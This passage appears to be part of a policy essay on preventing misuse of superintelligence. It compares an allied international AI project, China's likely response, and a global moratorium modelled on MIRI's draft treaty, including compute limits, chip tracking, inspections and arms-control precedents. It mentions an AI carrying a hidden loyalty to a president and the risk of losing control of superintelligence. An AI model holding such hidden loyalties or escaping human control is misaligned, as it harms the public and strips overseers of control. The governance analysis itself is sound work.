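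Having several observers also makes detection more likely. If eight foreign governments each had an independent 20% chance of discovering and exposing a hidden loyalty in the AI, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%. The real figure would be lower, because the inspectors might all miss the same thing and allied governments might keep quiet to preserve their defence ties. Still, one public warning would give American judges, legislators and officers evidence they might not have been able to get themselves.

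Foreign witnesses, though, would care most about attempts to dominate their own countries. If a president used the AI only against his opponents at home, allies might decide that it was none of their business, or accept a share of the intelligence in return for silence. An international project is therefore likely to protect allies from the United States better than it protects Americans from their president. It would be a useful addition to domestic checks but a poor substitute for them.

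### How China might respond

Forethought would encourage China to join, but not as a founder, because it presumes the United States would not agree to that. If China stayed out but kept to the rules and gave up its own frontier AI, it would get about 1% of the shares, based on its population. It could buy more if it joined, but it could not outvote the United States. China could easily object, as the Soviet Union did to the Baruch Plan, that the organisation would be American in practice.

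Belfield would exclude China because he thinks the risk of espionage is too high. But he thinks a joint project would frighten China less than an American one, because a president would struggle to secretly persuade several allies to join a surprise attack. The project could also show Beijing edited versions of its safety tests or accept inspections. Bostrom hopes that Chinese investors with shares in American companies would have less reason to race or to sabotage those companies. He admits that this isn't enough at present to make rivals abandon their own projects, and that China might be more willing to give up its projects for a joint project between governments than for an American company.

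These measures might reassure China about a sudden attack, but they do less to reassure it about its long-term position. The coalition would include the countries that control the chip supply chain, and it would cut China off from AI trade if China kept training frontier models. It would promise to respect Chinese sovereignty, but the United States would hold most of the votes. China would have good reason to continue its own programme, and perhaps to threaten sabotage. Data centres in Germany or Japan would also draw those countries into any conflict over the project.

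If China stayed out and kept racing, the coalition would have less time for the pauses that justify its monopoly. A president could also argue that foreign vetoes were too dangerous when a Chinese breakthrough might be weeks away. The allies would fear that breakthrough too, and might agree to suspend their vetoes.

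## A global moratorium when no leader is trusted

The members of an international project might suspend their safeguards in a crisis, which could leave one leader in command of superintelligence. A moratorium would avoid this by stopping everyone from building superintelligence. People who distrust all the leaders who might take command might find that worth a long delay in the benefits of AI.

### The argument from distrust

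The argument starts with the best technical outcome, in which superintelligence does exactly what its commander wants. If AI replaces the people who might have refused orders, an abuse of power could last indefinitely, so even a modest chance of abuse is a serious danger. A leader can therefore be a bad choice even if they are unlikely to become a tyrant, and a good leader will eventually hand over command to a successor.

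If a rival head of state, a company's chief executive and a council of allied governments are not trustworthy enough either, then both winning and losing the race are dangerous, and an agreement that nobody builds superintelligence becomes more attractive than both.

This argument supports an agreement to stop, not stopping alone. In the earlier payoff example, distrust of domestic leaders made mutual restraint more valuable but rarely justified stopping while a rival continued. The argument is also weaker for someone who thinks a well-designed council, or an AI trained to refuse unlawful orders, would be safe enough.

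### Distrust of leaders and fear of losing control

The more common argument for a moratorium is that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, so it would be dangerous whoever built it, even a trusted leader.

If *a* is the chance of losing control of a superintelligence, and *m* is the chance that leaders abuse one they do control, the chance of either disaster is *a* + (1 − *a*)*m*. With invented values of 10% for *a* and 30% for *m*, the total is 37%, of which the risk of abuse adds 27 points. If *a* is 90%, the total is 93%, and the risk of abuse adds only three points. Distrust of leaders therefore matters most to people who expect engineers to keep control, such as Hadshar and Davidson, and adds little for researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who consider loss of control the default outcome.

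The two arguments also imply different conditions for ending a moratorium. Proof that superintelligence would obey its commander would remove the fear of losing control but make a distrusted commander more dangerous. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that nobody has settled what conditions should be met before governments relax the limits. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. Requiring public support comes closer to addressing distrust, though a popular leader could win that support and still abuse power.

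A ban on more capable systems would also leave governments with the AI they already have. The ban might prevent a permanent dictatorship, but officials could still use existing models to watch their critics.

### A national project or a halt

Barnett and Scher compare four paths for AI. They prefer the one that starts with an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technical tools needed to stop dangerous AI work anywhere in the world. Governments could build it before deciding whether to use it. On this path, a halt would follow and might last for decades. The table shows how Barnett and Scher rate the risks of each path.

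| Path | Losing control of AI | Misuse by malicious or careless people | War between great powers | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Lightly regulated companies | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are based on judgment. The halt scores better than a single national project on every risk except misuse, where they score equally because the project would also keep dangerous models away from terrorists.

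However, a halt is rated no better than lightly regulated companies on the risk of a lasting bad regime, so these ratings give someone who worries only about dictatorship no reason to prefer a halt to something like the present arrangement. Barnett and Scher answer that the present arrangement can't last, because governments will get more involved as AI affects their security. The comparison therefore supports a halt on grounds of distrust mainly if the alternative is the national project that Aschenbrenner predicts.

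They also think a national project could switch to designing technology to enforce a halt if it decided its work was too dangerous. But a government that had spent a fortune trying to beat China might be slow to reach that conclusion.

### MIRI's draft agreement

Six months later, Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and a colleague published MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. It borrows from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons, as did an earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), but it goes into much more detail about how governments would check on one another.

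The treaty's main limits are on the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Anyone could train a model with fewer than 10²² operations without permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to submit its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run. The treaty would ban larger runs, as well as the use of more than 10²³ operations to modify an existing model. The ceiling of 10²⁴ is a thousandth of the level above which Forethought's coalition would require approval. Between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the ceiling by mid-2025, and the treaty would let people keep using them.

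Within 120 days, any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility, though the owners could keep the chips. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations but two years to perform 10²⁴, so a small unmonitored group couldn't easily break the ban. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory, which is feasible because one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors.

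Inspectors could check what the chips are doing by using cameras, measuring power consumption and rerunning some of the declared work. They could also require slow cables between the chips, since training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. Chips that report on their own use might eventually replace some inspectors, but the technology could take two to five years to develop.

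The treaty would also ban research that makes training more efficient. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, a task that needs 16 chips today will need fewer than two in two years. A December 2025 post by the MIRI Technical Governance Team suggests that the computing power needed to match existing models might fall by as much as 60-fold a year. At that rate, a task that needs 16 chips today would need only one in about eight months.

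Governments would first respond to violators with measures such as sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, they could use cyberattacks or military strikes on the facilities, and would have to explain publicly what they had attacked and when they would stop. A country could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large groups of chips. A government determined to build superintelligence would be very unlikely to comply. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

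Progress in AI has already made the plan harder to carry out. In August 2025, they thought merely running existing models would probably not do much to advance superintelligence. By late 2026, Anthropic's models were doing much of the work of improving AI. A moratorium that began now would probably have to restrict how people use existing models, which would need more intrusive monitoring.

### Trusting governments to enforce a halt

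The main objection to a moratorium is that the inspectors, police and possibly air forces needed to enforce it answer to the leaders its supporters distrust. Under MIRI's draft, officials could interview AI researchers and track where they work. A government could use these powers to harass a company that criticised it, or to spy on researchers while claiming to look for banned work.

Scher and colleagues accept this risk but think the present course is much worse, because it would leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the first superintelligence. They add that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts the publication of nuclear research. People who object to that surveillance will not find this reassuring.

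Still, letting leaders enforce a halt requires less trust than letting them command a superintelligence. An official who abuses inspection powers needs other people to carry out the orders, and courts or voters may be able to undo the damage. Enforcement also doesn't depend on one government's good faith. If a president ordered American inspectors to ignore a secret American project, Chinese inspectors would have a strong reason to expose it.

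However, a long moratorium would give more leaders a chance to abuse their powers. Suppose it lasted through five presidencies, each with an independent 20% chance of a serious abuse. The chance of at least one abuse would be 67%, compared with 20% for a single president with superintelligence. The expected number of abuses would be five times as high, so the moratorium would be safer only if each abuse did less than a fifth as much harm as one by a president with superintelligence. That seems very likely if nobody could remove a president who had superintelligence.

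A more serious problem is that the enforcers are in the best position to cheat. MIRI's draft allows foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites. These would presumably include military data centres, where a president would be most likely to hide a project. Registering the country's chips and moving them into fewer places would also make them easier for a president to seize. A rival country could disable them more easily too, especially if each country had kill switches for the other's data centres, but the draft mentions those switches only as an option.

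### Secret programmes

A cheating government would need to hide either many chips or a very efficient method. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can find data centres with 100,000 H100s and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect groups of fewer than 100 to be hard to find.

At the assumed speeds, 1,000 hidden chips would pass the ban's computing threshold in about 12 days. They would perform 10²⁵ operations, somewhat fewer than were used to train GPT-4, in about four months, but 10²⁷ operations would take 32 years. A hidden programme with only 1,000 chips would therefore be unlikely to reach superintelligence with known methods.

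A breakthrough in methods is harder to guard against. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research, few enough for governments to interview many of them. They propose protecting whistleblowers from retaliation and offering them asylum, but concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers might escape notice.

### What happened to the ban on biological weapons

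The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, shows how a ban can fail without inspections. It prohibited developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but it gave nobody the right to inspect a suspected laboratory. A country could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped draft the treaty but expanded its secret programme after signing. Much of the work took place in an organisation called Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine producer. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and American officials who suspected otherwise couldn't prove it.

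Other governments learned the scale of the programme only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged it in 1992. Some people in the programme had thought the Americans were cheating too. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, believed this until he toured American sites in December 1991 and saw that their weapons work had ended. Inspections in the 1970s might have exposed the Soviet programme and might also have removed one of its justifications.

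Treaties with inspections have a better but imperfect record. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles and inspected each other's bases. At one Soviet factory, American inspectors watched the gates around the clock and could scan large vehicles. The inspections ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of developing a banned missile in the years that followed, and withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

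Inspectors can also look in the wrong place. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and international inspectors regularly checked its declared nuclear material in the 1980s without discovering its secret bomb programme. In 1997, the International Atomic Energy Agency approved a model agreement that gave inspectors more power to look for undeclared material.

A large data centre, like a missile factory, is hard to hide. Research on better training methods is easier to hide because, like the Soviet biological weapons programme, it can look like ordinary civilian science and needs little space. Inspectors are therefore much more likely to be able to enforce a limit on chips than a limit on this research.

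MIRI's draft also repeats a weakness of the Biological Weapons Convention. If a country suspects an undeclared site, it can ask for a challenge inspection, which must begin within 24 hours of approval. But the Executive Council must approve the inspection unanimously, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft bases these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which is stronger because blocking an inspection takes a three-quarters vote of its council. Even so, no member requested a challenge inspection in that treaty's first 25 years.

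### Unequal compliance

Even under the same rules, the United States would probably find it harder to cheat than China, because American employees and journalists are freer to expose a secret project. Citizens who distrust their own president might welcome this, but the president would see it as a disadvantage. Inspectors stationed in both countries would reduce this difference at declared sites, but each government would rely mainly on its own spies to find undeclared ones.

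The consequences of cheating could also be much worse than they were with biological weapons. The United States kept its promise to give up those weapons while the Soviet Union broke it, but American nuclear weapons still deterred a Soviet attack. If superintelligence brought a decisive military advantage, one successful violation could leave other countries unable to defend themselves. This risk is the strongest reason for a distrustful government to stay out of a moratorium.

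Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. They propose denying advanced chips and the machines for making them to countries outside the agreement, while letting members have both under supervision.

### Power in the enforcement body

An organisation that controls the world's AI chips could become dangerous itself. The draft's Coalition Technical Body would track chips, approve research methods and decide which large training runs were safe enough to exempt. Its head could change the limits at once in an emergency, but the changes would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved them. The United States and China could each veto its decisions, so its officials would have little chance of seizing power.

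However, Washington and Beijing could together amend the treaty without the other members' consent. If their leaders decided to end the moratorium and build superintelligence together, other countries would have no vote under the treaty to stop them. Scher and colleagues kept the council small so that it could act quickly, and they expect it to grow. Adding governments that neither power controls would make such a deal harder, but it would also make every inspection harder to approve, because approval must be unanimous.

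The rule would also protect the two powers from punishment. The council is supposed to review whether each military strike was necessary and proportionate, but the United States could veto a finding against itself. Smaller countries would have to trust that neither power would use the treaty as a pretext to attack them.

### What a moratorium would give up

About 60 million people die each year, and if superintelligence could soon prevent a large share of those deaths, a ten-year moratorium might lead to hundreds of millions of avoidable deaths. Scher and colleagues would reduce this loss by allowing existing models, specialised AI for fields such as medicine, and some exemptions for larger training runs. These might provide many of the benefits of superintelligence, but nobody knows what share.

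A moratorium gives up less expected benefit when the public distrusts its leaders, because they might keep the cures for their supporters or use the AI to rule without consent. However, waiting does not make leaders more trustworthy. Scientists could use the time to study how to control AI, but politicians who benefit from weak checks on their power would have to agree to strengthen them. Someone who supports a moratorium because of distrust should therefore want progress on those checks to be a condition for lifting it. Scher and colleagues mention power concentration as a problem that leaders may want to solve before lifting the restrictions, but their draft does not require it.

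### Where governments stand

Pauses, slowdowns and moratoriums differ in ways that matter for trust, though people often use the terms interchangeably. A pause stops work for a limited time, as Anthropic's six-week delay did. A slowdown lets work continue at a lower rate. Both still let the same companies and governments build superintelligence later. A moratorium prevents them from doing so until they agree to lift it. It may also be easier to check than a slowdown, because inspectors can compare a training run with a fixed limit, while governments might argue about whether a rival had slowed down enough.

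In September 2026, Amodei called for a slowdown in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. None of this amounts to a moratorium, and the companies could back out.

President Trump has rejected even binding international rules, although most Americans have told pollsters they want AI development to slow or stop. At a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow it, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. He did say AI had some bad elements and needed careful management. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global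 AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) contrasts this with Xi Jinping's call for the two countries to coordinate on safety. Xi did not offer to stop developing AI either.

The two governments have nevertheless started to talk. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that in September they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. They had not yet settled the details of the incident channel on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*.

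After the meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a Chinese state news agency's account in which Xi spoke more generally of keeping AI under human control. Such a promise would limit how armies use AI but not how capable it becomes, and it would be very hard to check from outside. It also wouldn't stop a leader from personally misusing AI, because the AI would still be under human control.

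Much of the progress seems to depend on the relationship between Trump and Xi. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Trump told Xi they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". A moratorium might have to outlast both leaders by decades, and people who distrust both would want it to rest on inspections rather than on their relationship.

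MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a gradual route to a moratorium. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure, and would begin tracking chips at home. Then they would open secure channels between senior officials and warn each other before major training runs. They would negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them only after that. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* advises against settling for measures that merely keep a future halt possible, on the grounds that the situation is already out of control. The incident channel would fit early in MIRI's route, but nothing the two governments have announced would limit training or let either inspect the other's data centres.
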